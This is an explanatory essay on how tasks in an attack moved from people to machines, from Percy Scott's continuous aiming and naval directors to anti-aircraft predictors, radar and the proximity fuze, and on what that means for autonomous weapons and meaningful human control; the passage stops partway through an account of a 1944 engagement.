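# Human control of weapons from gun stabilisers to GPS-guided bombs, and whether autonomous weapons are a new problem

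## The tasks in an attack and the terms used for control

Human control of a weapon depends on which parts of an attack people carry out and which they leave to machines. Since about 1900, engineers have built devices that keep a gun steady on a rolling ship, calculate where an aircraft will be when a shell reaches it, release a bomb at the right instant and steer it to a set of coordinates. People mostly still chose what to attack. Some weapons can now strike anything that matches a stored sensor pattern, without a person approving each strike. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to regulate these weapons (Anews, 2026, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*).

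It is hard to tell whether autonomous weapons continue the older development or break with it unless "control" is divided into separate tasks. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task. They compare a landmine with a toaster. Both use a simple mechanical switch and work without a person once somebody has set them, but their risks are very different.

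### Ten tasks

When a warship fires its gun at another ship 10 km away, or an aircraft drops a bomb on a truck driving along a road, people or machines have to complete the same ten tasks, though the ninth is skipped if the weapon is unguided.

1. Find the target. A lookout on the warship sees smoke on the horizon, or a radar operator sees an echo. In the aircraft, a crew member notices a warm dot moving across an infrared display.
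2. Identify it. The ship's officers compare the other vessel's outline and radio signals with those of known warships, since it could be a ferry. The aircrew have to tell an army truck from a bus.
3. Decide to attack. The captain may hold fire on a ship that is certainly hostile because a neutral vessel lies close behind it. The aircrew may wait until the truck has left a village.
4. Locate it. The ship's crew measure range and bearing. The aircrew need the truck's position on the ground and their own position, height and speed.
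5. Predict where it will be. If the shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, a ship moving at 10 metres per second has gone 200 m in the meantime. A bomb from 5,000 m falls for about half a minute, and a truck doing 54 km/h covers nearly 500 m in that time.
6. Aim. The gun crew lay the gun, meaning that they point it in direction and elevation. An error of one degree in direction puts the shell about 175 m to one side at 10 km. A pilot with an unguided bomb aims by flying the whole aircraft along the right line.
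7. Hold steady. The ship rolls and its barrel swings with it, unless a stabiliser (a device that keeps a gun or sight pointed the same way while the ship or vehicle under it moves) cancels the motion. In the aircraft, turbulence disturbs the bomb sight in the same way.
8. Time the release or the fuze. Without a stabiliser, the gunner has to fire at the instant when the roll brings the barrel to the right elevation. On some shells the crew must also set the fuze, the part that sets off the explosive, to work after so many seconds. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second that releases its bomb a tenth of a second late throws it 20 m too far.
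9. Steer in flight. Nobody can do anything about an ordinary shell once it has left the barrel, while a guided shell has small fins that turn it. A guided bomb has them too.
10. Assess the result. The gun crew watch whether the splash rises short of the enemy ship or beyond it, and correct the next shot. The aircrew look at what is left of the truck and at who else was nearby.

Gunners call the measuring and calculating in this list fire control. Armed forces often use coarser lists. A US Army targeting manual has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. Six steps are enough for a headquarters, but the single step "engage" covers most of the pointing, firing and guiding, the tasks for which machines were introduced earliest and in the greatest variety.

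One crew does not necessarily do all ten tasks. In a planned air attack, staff may find, identify and locate the target days before take-off. This is part of the targeting process, the staff work by which a military organisation finds, checks and approves targets and assigns weapons to them.

### Skill and judgement

Six of the ten tasks, from locating to steering, are tasks of skill. Anyone can measure afterwards, in metres or fractions of a second, how well the crew or the machine did them, and a device with a smaller error is better at the job. Identifying and deciding are tasks of judgement. The vehicle on the road is a truck, but whether it is a military target may depend on who is using it and for what. A better instrument cannot settle whether to bomb it now, with houses 200 m away.

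Finding and assessing involve both skill and judgement. Measuring how far a shell fell short takes skill, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), in their targeting doctrine, also expect the people who assess an attack to estimate the harm to civilians and recommend whether to strike again.

People who work on the subject dispute this division. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, takes a broad view of which tasks are sensitive. In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), it counts searching, detecting, identifying, tracking, selecting and attacking among a weapon's "critical functions". Scharre and Horowitz take a much narrower view. They consider a weapon still only "semi-autonomous" as long as a person picks the specific target or group of targets, even if the machine finds, tracks, identifies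 and ranks targets.

Steering is the hardest task to separate from selecting a target. Some critics say that a missile with its own sensor selects its target, because the sensor determines what the missile flies towards. Scharre and Horowitz reply that the person who launched it had already chosen the target. That seems right for a missile that locked on to one aircraft before launch. It is less convincing for a missile that flies to a point in the sky, switches on its sensor there and heads for whatever fits its target description. The pilot has to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in view when the sensor switches on. If a different aircraft has strayed into view, the steering mechanism may do part of the selecting.

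Human control also depends on how much the person launching a weapon knows about its target, not on the hardware alone. Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless someone launches it at a radar already known to be there. The Israeli Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, searching a wide area for a radar that nobody had in mind at launch. The two may have equally simple sensors, but the person launching the HARM knows more about what it will attack.

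A person can also formally keep the judgement while machines supply nearly everything it is based on. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has no picture of it, only radar data, height, speed and the reply, or lack of one, to an electronic identification system. The pilot still decides, as Scharre and Horowitz rightly insist, but a computer does most of the identification. Allies can differ on when identification has to happen. In a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, Italy holds that positive identification belongs to the execution phase only in "dynamic targeting", the procedure for targets that turn up at short notice. On that reading, staff may finish identifying a planned target well before anyone flies towards it.

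### Loops, homing and autonomy

An open-loop system, such as an unguided shell in flight, acts on a setting worked out beforehand and does not check the result. A closed-loop system measures its own error and corrects it without human action. For example, when a gun drifts half a degree from the ordered direction, the system detects the error and a motor turns the gun back. If a gunner instead watches the splash and orders a correction, the gun itself remains open-loop because a person is finding and correcting the error.

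People who debate autonomous weapons use "loop" differently, to refer to the choice of target. A human is "in the loop" if they choose each target or specific group of targets, and "on the loop" if the system picks targets and fires while they watch and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can step in. A missile can therefore steer itself in a closed loop and still have a human in the loop, because someone chose the ship it is heading for.

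Homing means steering towards something the weapon's own sensor detects, such as sound, heat, radar signals or reflected laser light. A bomb guided by GPS, the American satellite navigation system, flies to coordinates instead, so it hits the same spot even if a target truck has driven away. Laser-guided bombs can be classed either way. They home on reflected laser light, but Scharre and Horowitz group them with weapons that fly to a place because a person points the laser at the spot.

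An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments and organisations word this definition differently, and which existing weapons it covers depends on the wording. Anews explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that someone flies and fires by remote control is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon also does not need artificial intelligence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes autonomy as a machine's ability to sense, decide and act, where the deciding can be very crude. It gives the example of a landmine whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two limits. Most discussions leave mines out because a mine stays where somebody put it, but a far more elaborate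 weapon may also run on fixed rules.

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must know enough about each use of force and have enough influence over it. In 2016 the ICRC found broad agreement that people must keep control, but much less agreement on what would make that control "meaningful". Most of the practical disagreement lies between the view that it is enough for someone to program the weapon sensibly and choose to launch it in a particular place, and the view that a person must judge every attack.

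### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, places three duties on whoever plans or carries out an attack. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller weapon or a different hour, or calling off the attack.

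Distinction applies mainly to the task of identifying, and proportionality to the task of deciding. Precautions apply to every task, including tasks of skill, since a crew that knows its bombs scatter widely has to allow for that. The ICRC stresses that these rules apply to human beings, who cannot transfer the obligations to a machine. A commander may still use a machine to help meet them, but one who hands identification to a weapon needs to know beforehand how the weapon will behave in that particular place. The ICRC therefore treats unpredictable effects as a serious legal risk in themselves.

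### What accuracy is worth

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), which is the radius of the circle, centred on the aim point, within which half the weapons land. The *circular error probable* entry in the Department of Defense's military dictionary gives much the same definition but does not specify the centre. *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* allows the centre to be either the target or the average point of impact. The choice matters because bombs that land close together but far from the target have a small CEP around their average point of impact and a large one around the target.

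Suppose that the misses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction, centred on the target. If σ is the standard deviation in any one direction, a bomb lands outside a circle of radius r with probability exp(−r²/2σ²). For such a spread the CEP is 1.1774σ, as Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, sets out. Putting one into the other gives the chance that a single bomb lands within r of the centre:

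P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

When r equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and P is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. If n bombs fall independently, the chance that they all miss is the chance of a single bomb missing, raised to the power n. A 90% chance of at least one hit therefore requires about 3.32 × (CEP/r)² bombs, rounded up.

In this example, the target has a radius of 15 m, about the size of a large building, and any bomb that lands inside it counts as a hit.

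| CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.17% | 1,329 |
| 100 m | 1.5% | 148 |
| 30 m | 16% | 14 |
| 10 m | 79% | 2 |

The number of bombs needed is proportional to the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts the number to about a quarter. Reducing the CEP from 300 m to 10 m reduces the number from about 1,330 to two. With a CEP of 300 m, roughly half of the bombs would fall more than 300 m from the target, which in a town is a legal problem as well as a supply problem.

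The formula gives a best case, though. Real bombs often scatter more along the line of flight than across it, and Washburn remarks that people apply the formula in such cases anyway. A shared error, such as a misaligned sight or a wrong map position, is worse because it shifts every bomb in the same direction. The misses are then no longer independent, and extra bombs help far less. If the crew dropping the accurate bomb, with its 10 m spread, had coordinates that were 50 m off, fewer than one bomb in 10,000 would hit the 15 m target, and two bombs would almost certainly both miss.

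Even with that caveat, saving ammunition is a main reason why militaries automated aiming. Speed is another, because a missile flying at the speed of sound crosses 5 km in about 15 seconds, which leaves little time for a person to measure, calculate and point. Range matters too, because a one-degree error causes a miss of 175 m at 10 km and 350 m at 20 km, and nobody can aim by eye at a target beyond the horizon. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that planners also hope to gain endurance, coordination between weapons and savings in manpower from autonomy.

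Dropping fewer bombs also exposes crews to less danger. If an aircraft carries ten bombs, dropping 1,329 takes 133 flights over the target, each within range of any guns defending it, while dropping two takes only one flight.

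## Naval guns and indirect artillery fire, 1898 to 1918

Before 1898, a naval gunner did most of the skilled tasks in an attack himself, by eye and in a few seconds. Percy Scott, the British officer who did most to change this, learned the old method at the Royal Navy's gunnery school in 1878. In *Fifty Years in the Royal Navy* (1919), Scott recalled that the gunner stood about six feet behind the gun and pulled a string when two V-shaped pieces of metal on the gun lined up with the target. He had to keep all three in focus at once, the nearest six feet away and the farthest 3,000.

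The barrel moved with the ship, so after setting it for the range, the gunner waited for the roll to bring the sights up to the target and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. A torpedo lieutenant from HMS Vernon argued that this delay differed from man to man. A machine built to prove his theory measured the delay by marking a revolving cylinder when a needle moved and again when the man pulled a string. Many hundreds of seamen passed through the gunnery school, and Scott reckoned that one or two in a hundred became really good shots.

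### Why the roll matters

If air resistance is ignored, a shell that leaves the barrel at speed v and elevation angle a lands at a distance

R = v² sin(2a)/g

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 800 metres per second and 5 degrees, R is about 11.3 km. Air resistance makes the real range shorter, but the formula shows how sensitive the shot is. At 5.1 degrees the shell lands about 220 m farther away, which is enough to miss a battleship.

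If the ship rolls 5 degrees to each side in a ten-second cycle, the barrel swings at about 3 degrees per second as the ship passes upright, so it moves through 0.1 degrees in about 0.03 seconds. A gunner can allow for a constant reaction time but not for variation from shot to shot, and a variation of 0.03 seconds is enough to shift the fall of the shell by those 220 m.

In the 1890s crews practised at much shorter ranges, where the shell flies almost flat and the error changes the height at which it reaches the target. At 1,600 yards (about 1,460 m), this ship's roll carries the gun's aim across the full height of a 25-foot target in less than a tenth of a second.

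### Continuous aiming

In 1898 Scott commanded a small cruiser, HMS Scylla. During one practice the ship rolled in a swell and the gunners shot badly, except for one man. Scott saw that he kept turning his elevating wheel, the handwheel that raises and lowers the barrel, so that his sight stayed on the target throughout the roll.

To teach the others, Scott designed a practice machine the crew called the "Dotter". A frame with a bull's-eye moved up and down opposite the muzzle at about the rate of a ship's roll. The gunner followed it with his wheel, and when he pressed the trigger, a pencil marked on a card how far off he was. Scott also gave the guns telescopic sights. A man with one eye at a telescope could not also adjust the sight for range, so Scott added one man, the sight-setter, to each gun crew. The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, reprimanded him for this but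 adopted the sight-setter four years later.

The American historian Morison (1950), whose study is better known by its later title, "Gunfire at Sea", adds that Scott changed the gear ratio of the elevating wheel so that the gunner could raise and lower the barrel faster. Scott himself gave all the credit to the Dotter. In either case, the gunner still aimed and fired, and no machine had taken over any of his tasks. He now also stabilised the gun, so he no longer had to wait for the right instant to fire.

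In May 1899 Scylla's 4.7-inch guns hit with 56 of 70 rounds, or 80%. Scott's next ship, HMS Terrible, scored 80 hits from 104 rounds in 1900, when the fleet average was 28%. By 1907 that average had reached 79%. Scott is a partisan witness who wrote his memoir partly out of grievance against the Admiralty, and he gives the 1905 average as 56% on one page and 51% on another, but he did take three officers from other ships as umpires for the Scylla shoot. More seriously, these were peacetime tests at short range, and better sights, better targets and competition between ships contributed to the later gains.

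The American figures are more dramatic but harder to compare, because they set five ordinary crews against one very good gunner. Morison reports that in 1899 five US ships fired at an old lightship for five minutes each and hit it twice. Six years later one gunner made 15 hits in a minute at the same range. Results in war were no better than in the 1899 practice. Morison counts 121 hits from 9,500 American shots in the Spanish-American War of 1898, or 1.3%, while *Naval Guns*, an encyclopedia article, gives 4% for the battle off Santiago.

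### The US Navy's resistance

William Sims, an American lieutenant who met Scott on the China coast, modified the gear on his own ship, trained its gunners in the new method and sent 13 long reports to Washington. Morison divides the response into three stages. At first nobody answered, and cockroaches ate parts of the filed reports. Then the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, the office in charge of the guns, replied that American equipment was as good as British, that any fault lay in shipboard training, and that continuous aiming was impossible. In tests, five men had been unable to work the elevating gear of a six-inch gun fast enough to cancel a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

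The Bureau had run the tests on dry land, where the men had to swing the whole mass of the gun up and down. At sea, a balanced barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, so the gunner has far less work to do.

In the third stage, officials called Sims an egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence. He wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in late 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

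Morison, who also wrote Sims's biography, thinks the officials were protecting the navy's ranks and daily routines as well as their own designs. A navy organises both around its weapons, so a new way of shooting threatened them. Gunnery officers did become much more important after 1903. His reading of this one case is persuasive, though a simpler explanation for much of the officials' resistance is that the man criticising the equipment was junior, rude and 8,000 miles away.

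### One trigger for all the guns

As ranges grew, gunners needed to keep the barrel steady and also allow for the target's movement while the shell was in the air. In a 1909 talk at a London club, Scott said that a shell takes 12 seconds to travel five miles (8 km). A ship crossing at 20 knots (10.3 metres per second) covers about 120 m in that time, so the gun has to point that far ahead of it. This correction is called lead.

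Crews also needed to see where their shells fell, since the first shot at such a distance rarely hit. Each splash was taller than a battleship's mast, but if the guns fired independently, nobody could tell which gun had made which splash. So an officer high on the mast began to give all the guns the same range and lead and to correct them together. According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy textbook, American ships first used buzzers to signal when to fire. The guns went off at different moments during the buzz, so engineers wired one master key into all the guns' firing circuits.

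This took most of the thinking away from the man at the gun, and some officers disliked that. The American paper *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing* (1904) attacks the "persistent traditional opinion" that the gunner should be a real marksman who estimates the range, watches the splash and allows for the wind. *Fire Control* (1904) assumes that trained men will hit if somebody gives them the right sight settings. It still requires the captain to direct the fire, and holds that he alone is responsible even when he delegates the work.

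Scott's "director" of 1905 went further and moved the aiming itself away from the guns. It worked in four steps:

1. A gunner in a tower on the mast, the director layer, kept a master sight on the target. The sight was offset for range and lead.
2. Electric cables carried the sight's movements to a dial at each gun, where they turned a pointer.
3. The gun crew turned their gun until a second pointer, linked to the gun, matched the first. They did not need to see the target.
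4. The director layer closed a single key, and every gun that was ready fired at once.

In a heavy sea, the layer could again wait for the roll to bring the sight onto the target before closing the firing key, but now one person timed the firing for the whole ship.

In November 1912 the Admiralty tested the director in HMS Thunderer against HMS Orion, which had a reputation as the best shooting ship in the navy. Both fired for three minutes at towed targets 9,000 yards away. Scott says that Thunderer made six times as many hits. *The Fleet's Motto*, a newspaper report of March 1913, puts her accuracy 300 to 400% above Orion's, or four to five times as good. Another newspaper reported that the director had lost a further trial, and Scott replies only that newspapers are not always accurate. The size of the director's advantage is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it had one,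 since Admiral John Jellicoe, who ran the 1912 trial and later commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland, wrote that the battle converted the remaining sceptics.

Only eight British battleships had the director when war broke out in 1914. Scott, who had invented it, blamed its absence for the loss of two cruisers and about 1,500 men off Chile that November. But he was accusing the people who had delayed his invention, and the German ships also had more heavy guns and better light.

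### Machines that kept the range

Somebody had to work out the aim that the director transmitted. Crews measured the range with an optical rangefinder, a long tube that took in light at both ends. The operator turned a knob until two images of the target lined up, then read off the distance. Readings came irregularly, many were wrong, and the range kept changing between them because both ships were moving.

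The rate of change follows from the two ships' courses and speeds. Let α be the angle between the firing ship's course and the line to the target, and β the angle between the target's course and the same line continued beyond it. Then

rate of change of range = v(target) cos β − v(own) cos α

Suppose a ship steams at 20 knots with its target 60 degrees off the bow, and the target moves straight across the line of sight. The range closes by about 5 metres every second, or 300 metres a minute. The parts of the two speeds that lie across the line of sight similarly give the change in bearing.

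The firing ship knew its own course and speed but had to estimate the enemy's. Early in the twentieth century, officers began to plot successive ranges against time on paper. The slope of the line through the points gave the rate at which the range was changing, whatever the enemy's course. A clockwork "range clock" could then run at that rate and show the range between measurements. The Royal Navy also had the Dumaresq, a trigonometrical slide calculator that calculated rates from courses and speeds.

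Frederic Dreyer, a British naval officer, joined these parts into one machine, the Dreyer table. According to Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, it drew the clock's range as a line on the same paper as the rangefinder readings. The operators could see when the line and the readings drifted apart and reset the clock. They also smoothed the readings by eye and threw out those that looked absurd.

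The businessman Arthur Pollen had a more ambitious design, which combined range and bearing into a plot of the enemy's actual track. This required good gyroscopes to remove the firing ship's own swinging. His Argo clock continuously calculated the changing rates from the courses and speeds an operator entered. Dreyer kept range and bearing on separate plots, and his Mark I table could not handle rapid changes, according to Jutland 1916's *Range Finding and Course Plotting*.

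The American counterpart was the engineer Hannibal Ford's rangekeeper. The simplest model, the "Baby Ford", computed the rates of change of range and bearing and kept a running value of the range, according to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*.

A disc and a ball can add up a changing rate, such as the rate at which the range to a target changes. The disc turns at constant speed, and a ball resting on it turns faster the farther it sits from the disc's centre. If an operator or another part of the machine keeps that distance proportional to the rate, the number of turns the ball makes is proportional to the total change in range. Multiplying the same rate by the shell's time of flight and adding the result to the current range gives the range at which the shell and the target should meet.

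These machines had two weaknesses. Errors in the rate built up, so an error of 5 metres per second put the range out by 300 metres after a minute unless somebody corrected it. Their predictions were also right only if the enemy ship held its course. If it turned after the guns had fired, the shells landed where it would have been, and no improvement to the machine could have prevented this.

### The gyroscope

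A machine can correct for a ship's roll only if it can measure the vertical. Sailors in the age of sail judged the vertical by watching a round shot hung from a spar. But a pendulum on a ship responds to the ship's own movements as well as to gravity. A sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² tilts it by about 3 degrees, thirty times the error that moved the shell 220 m.

A gyroscope is a fast-spinning wheel mounted so that it can tilt freely. A push that would topple a stationary wheel turns a spinning wheel's axis only slowly, at a rate equal to the twisting force divided by the wheel's angular momentum. The axis of a heavy, fast wheel hardly drifts while the ship rolls around it. If the axis starts vertical, the angle between it and the deck gives the ship's tilt. Friction and the Earth's rotation still pull the axis off slowly, so designers add a weak correction based on the direction of gravity,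 averaged over many rolls.

According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, fire-control computers began taking the tilt of the deck as a constantly changing input during the First World War. The same principle later made powered stabilisers for tank guns possible.

By then many people shared the work that one gunner used to do.

| Task | Gunner in the 1890s | Battleship with a director, late in the war |
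|---|---|---|
| Decide to attack | Captain | Captain |
| Locate | Gunner or an officer, by estimate | Rangefinder operators |
| Predict | Gunner | Dreyer table or rangekeeper, with operators correcting it |
| Aim | Gunner | Director layer aims the sight, gun crews match pointers |
| Hold steady | Nobody, the gunner waited for the roll | Director layer and gun crews, on some ships with a gyroscope as reference |
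| Fire | Gunner | Director layer |
| Assess | Gunner | Spotter on the mast |

Prediction is the only task in the table for which a machine did most of the work. Matching pointers was a new task, and a strange one because people did it only until motors could follow the electrical signal directly.

### The dispute over Jutland

In 1913 the Admiralty chose Dreyer's tables over Pollen's system. Three years later, three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland, the main battle between the British and German fleets. Historians have argued ever since about whether the choice contributed to the losses.

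Jon Sumida revived Pollen's case, beginning with *British Capital Ship Design and Fire Control in the Dreadnought Era* (1979). Many historians came to believe that the Admiralty had picked an inferior system, partly plagiarised from Pollen's, and that this contributed to the loss of the battlecruisers Indefatigable and Queen Mary. In *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* (2005), John Brooks rejects the charge of plagiarism and argues that the Dreyer tables suited the conditions at Jutland better. He blames the losses mainly on poor training and on the tactics of David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers. He thinks Beatty's ships would have done even worse with Pollen's system.

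Pollen's clock had the advantage when someone had entered the enemy's course and speed correctly, but Dreyer's plots made it easier to see when those settings were wrong. In mist and smoke, with few good readings, seeing the errors may well have mattered more, which favours Brooks. The two designs were also less distinct than the quarrel suggests, because the Dreyer Mark II contained an Argo clock. Even if Sumida is right about the machines, a poorer calculator does not by itself explain why a ship exploded. It would have had to deprive the British of enough hits to leave German guns firing that they would otherwise have silenced.

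### Guns that fire from behind a hill

On a ship with a director, the person who closed the firing key was looking at the enemy, though the turret crews might see nothing. When armies used indirect fire, even the soldier who fired the gun could not see the target.

A field gun crew that could see its target could also be seen by the enemy, and by the early 1900s modern rifles and artillery could destroy a battery in the open within minutes. Armies therefore moved their guns behind hills and woods and posted observers elsewhere. At Tientsin in China in 1900, the country was too flat to see where the shells fell, so sailors from HMS Terrible leaned two long ladders against each other and put a man with a telescope at the top (Scott prints a picture of it). By 1915 most batteries on the Western Front fired indirectly, meaning at targets the gun crew could not see. They relied on a forward observer,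 a soldier who was posted where he could see the target and who reported to the guns by telephone.

The crew still need something to aim the sight at, so they choose an aiming point, such as a church spire or a post in the ground, and use a sight that can swivel independently of the barrel. Suppose the map shows the target at a bearing of 40 degrees from the gun and the spire at 300 degrees. The crew set the sight 100 degrees to the left of the barrel and turn the gun until the sight is on the spire. The barrel then points towards the target. For elevation, they look up the angle for the range in a table, adjust it for any difference in height between the gun and the target, and set it with a spirit level.

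The first shell usually misses. The observer sees it burst and telephones a correction. If one round falls beyond the target and another, fired 400 m shorter, falls in front of it, the target lies between them. Each further round, aimed at the middle of the gap, halves it, so three more reduce it from 400 m to 50 m. Somebody also has to convert the observer's directions for the guns, since a burst that the observer sees to the left of the target may be in line with the target as seen from the guns.

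Maps and observers could both be wrong, but the telephone was the weakest part of indirect fire. Shellfire cut the wires, and a battery without a line had to stop firing or continue by timetable. When infantry advancing behind a moving barrage met resistance, the barrage often moved on without them because nobody could get word to the gunners.

Indirect fire is the first clear case in which the person who fires cannot judge the target. The gunner who pulled the cord had an angle, a range and an order. He could check that he had set the angle correctly, but he could not tell whether he was firing at a trench or a field hospital. The observer at the other end of the wire could, so human judgement was still present, but it now depended on the observer describing the target honestly and the crew setting the right numbers.

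Late in the war, gunners also learned to fire without the observer's corrections. Surveyors fixed the exact positions of the guns, and crews allowed for wind, air temperature and the wear of each barrel. At Cambrai in November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire together, without ranging shots, on positions that staff had located beforehand, partly from air photographs. In such an attack, people might have identified the target days earlier, with nobody watching it when the shells arrived.

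Batteries also fired at night on crossroads and supply tracks behind enemy lines, at hours when staff officers expected traffic. People chose the place and time but did not know who would be on the road.

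## Anti-aircraft guns, 1935 to 1945

A bomber of the late 1930s moved about ten times as fast as a battleship, and gunners also had to work out its height. Bombers kept getting faster while engineers worked on the problem. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945, writes that bombers flew at 100 miles per hour in 1925 and at more than three times that speed ten years later.

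If a shell takes 15 seconds to reach a bomber's height, a bomber flying at 100 miles per hour moves nearly 700 m before it arrives. If the shell takes 30 seconds and the bomber is flying at 250 miles per hour, the gun must be aimed about 3.3 km ahead, a distance no gunner could judge by eye.

Direct hits were rare, so crews fired shells that burst after a set number of seconds. A burst more than about 10 m from the aircraft was useless, and a shell moving at 400 metres per second covers 10 m in a fortieth of a second. The crew had to set the fuze before they loaded the shell. If loading took a second longer than expected, a 250-mph bomber would be 110 m past the point where the shell burst.

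Gunners had little time to do any of this. Earl Chafee, who ran anti-aircraft work at the American company Sperry Gyroscope, calculated that a 100-mph bomber spent at most two and a half minutes within effective range. At 250 mph, that fell to one minute, and the shells had to reach the aircraft before it dropped its bombs. The gunners' one advantage was that a bomber had to fly straight and level for up to a minute while its crew lined up their bombsight. Predictors therefore assumed a constant course, speed and height.

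### The crew inside the predictor

Even if the aircraft flies straight, the calculation is circular. Predicting the aircraft's position requires the shell's flight time, which depends on that position. If the aircraft is 4,000 metres away and flying directly away at 100 metres per second, and the shell averages 500 metres per second, the first estimate of the flight time is 8 seconds. By then the aircraft is 4,800 metres away, and the shell needs 9.6 seconds to travel that far. Repeating the step gives 9.92 seconds, then 9.98, and the results approach 10 seconds, when the aircraft is 5,000 metres away.

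Sperry's T-6 director of 1930 ran this cycle mechanically. It took in the target's direction, elevation and height, and converted them into a position on a flat map. Like the naval machines, it then multiplied the target's speed along each coordinate by the shell's flight time and added the result to the target's present position. Metal cams, cones with an uneven surface, stored the gun's firing tables. Turning a cam set one quantity, sliding a pin along it set another, and the height of the pin gave the answer. The cams also gave a better value for the flight time, which the machine used to correct its prediction. Its outputs were a direction and an elevation for the guns, and a fuze setting.

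The T-6 needed nine operators, not counting those at the rangefinder and the guns. Two followed the aircraft through telescopes. One turned a handwheel until the height on his dial agreed with the rangefinder's reading, and two more matched dials for the aircraft's north-south and east-west speeds. Most of the others also matched dials, to carry results from one part of the machine to the next. More men at the guns turned the barrels by matching pointers. The British Vickers predictor, which the US Army had bought and studied in the 1920s, also depended on men matching pointers.

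Sperry called its operators "manual servo-mechanisms". A servomechanism, or servo, is a motor in a closed loop that turns a shaft until it reaches the ordered position. The T-6 already had two servos and Sperry could have fitted more, but it argued that people were simpler and that the job took little skill or judgement. Mindell doubts that the job took so little. The readings were noisy, and an operator who ignored an absurd jump was filtering the data, perhaps without noticing. Impossible inputs could also jam or damage the mechanism. Sperry may also have doubted its motors, since the next model had brakes to stop them swinging back and forth around the right position. The army adopted that model in 1934, and it needed only four operators.

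### Closing the links

Radar first replaced the men at the telescopes. On early American sets, an operator watched echoes on a screen and turned a handwheel to keep a marker on the right one. The SCR-584, which the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed from late 1940, tracked a target's direction and elevation automatically. Its beam pointed slightly off the antenna's axis and swept round that axis 30 times a second. An aircraft on the axis returned an echo of constant strength. When the aircraft was off the axis, the echo peaked each time the beam pointed closest to it, and motors turned the antenna until the peaks disappeared. Mindell gives the radar's accuracy as a twentieth of a degree, or about 9 m at a distance of 10 km.

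Bell Telephone Laboratories built the new predictor, the M-9. According to a famous story, the physicist David Parkinson dreamed in 1940 of a gun that never missed and had a part of the chart recorder he was designing on its side. The company's magazine, Bell Laboratories Record (1945), gave a less dramatic account, in which engineers noticed that the recorder posed the same servo problem as existing calculating machines. In the M-9, voltages represented distances and speeds, and servos did much of the arithmetic. To find the target's bearing A, for example, a circuit can form the voltage x cos A − y sin A, with x measured east and y north. This voltage is zero when A is the right bearing, so a motor can find the bearing by turning until the voltage reaches zero.

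The M-9 followed the same steps as the Sperry machines, and in the first tests its prototype did no better, perhaps slightly worse. The army had ordered 200 in November 1941, before those tests. It wanted predictors quickly, and Sperry's cams were very hard to make, with holes drilled to a ten-thousandth of an inch. The army was shorter of predictors than of accuracy, and said it would buy a worse machine if it could get enough of them.

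Connecting the radar to the predictor caused a new problem because the measured position jittered as the strongest reflection moved from one part of the aircraft to another. If one reading is 5 m too far left and the next, a second later, is 5 m too far right, the calculated speed is wrong by 10 m per second, and a prediction 20 seconds ahead is 200 m out. Taking the two readings ten seconds apart cuts that error to 20 m. But if the aircraft turns during those ten seconds, the predictor uses an outdated course.

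Power drives replaced the men who matched pointers at the guns. Sperry had experimented with such drives in the 1920s, but the army distrusted them until reports from the Battle of Britain changed its mind. Sperry delivered more than 3,500 drives in 1942.

The last part of the system was the proximity fuze, a small radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of the shell. Waves reflected from the aircraft return at a slightly different frequency because the shell and the aircraft are closing on each other. The transmitted and reflected waves combine to produce a beat with a frequency of 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second and a wavelength of 1.5 metres, that is 800 beats a second. The beat grows stronger as the shell approaches, and at a set strength a switch fires the explosive. The fuze no longer had to be set to a time, so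 slow loading didn't make the shell burst at the wrong moment, but the shell still had to pass close to the aircraft.

An article in The Conversation cites the proximity fuze as a case of taking the human "out of the loop". The fuze did take over timing the burst, but it would react to any aircraft the shell passed, friendly or hostile, so people still had to identify the aircraft before they fired.

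Automation also spread mistakes. When engineers used the new radar to track shells in flight, they found a significant error in the army's firing tables. Somebody had set up the gears of a calculating machine incorrectly, and the resulting numbers were built into the cams of every Sperry M-7 director, the army's main model in 1941. The error therefore affected every battery with an M-7, rather than the single shot a gunner would spoil by misreading a table.

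### One engagement

By 1944 a battery could have all four devices. An engagement with a flying bomb coming in over the sea at 160 metres per second would go roughly like this:

1. In a darkened van, radar operators see an echo 25 km out, about two and a half minutes away. They report it, and an officer chooses it as the target.
2. An operator points the antenna at it and switches to automatic tracking.
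3. The M-9 works out the bomb's speed and course, then the point where a shell would meet it. For a shell flight of ten seconds, that point lies 1.6 km ahead of the bomb.
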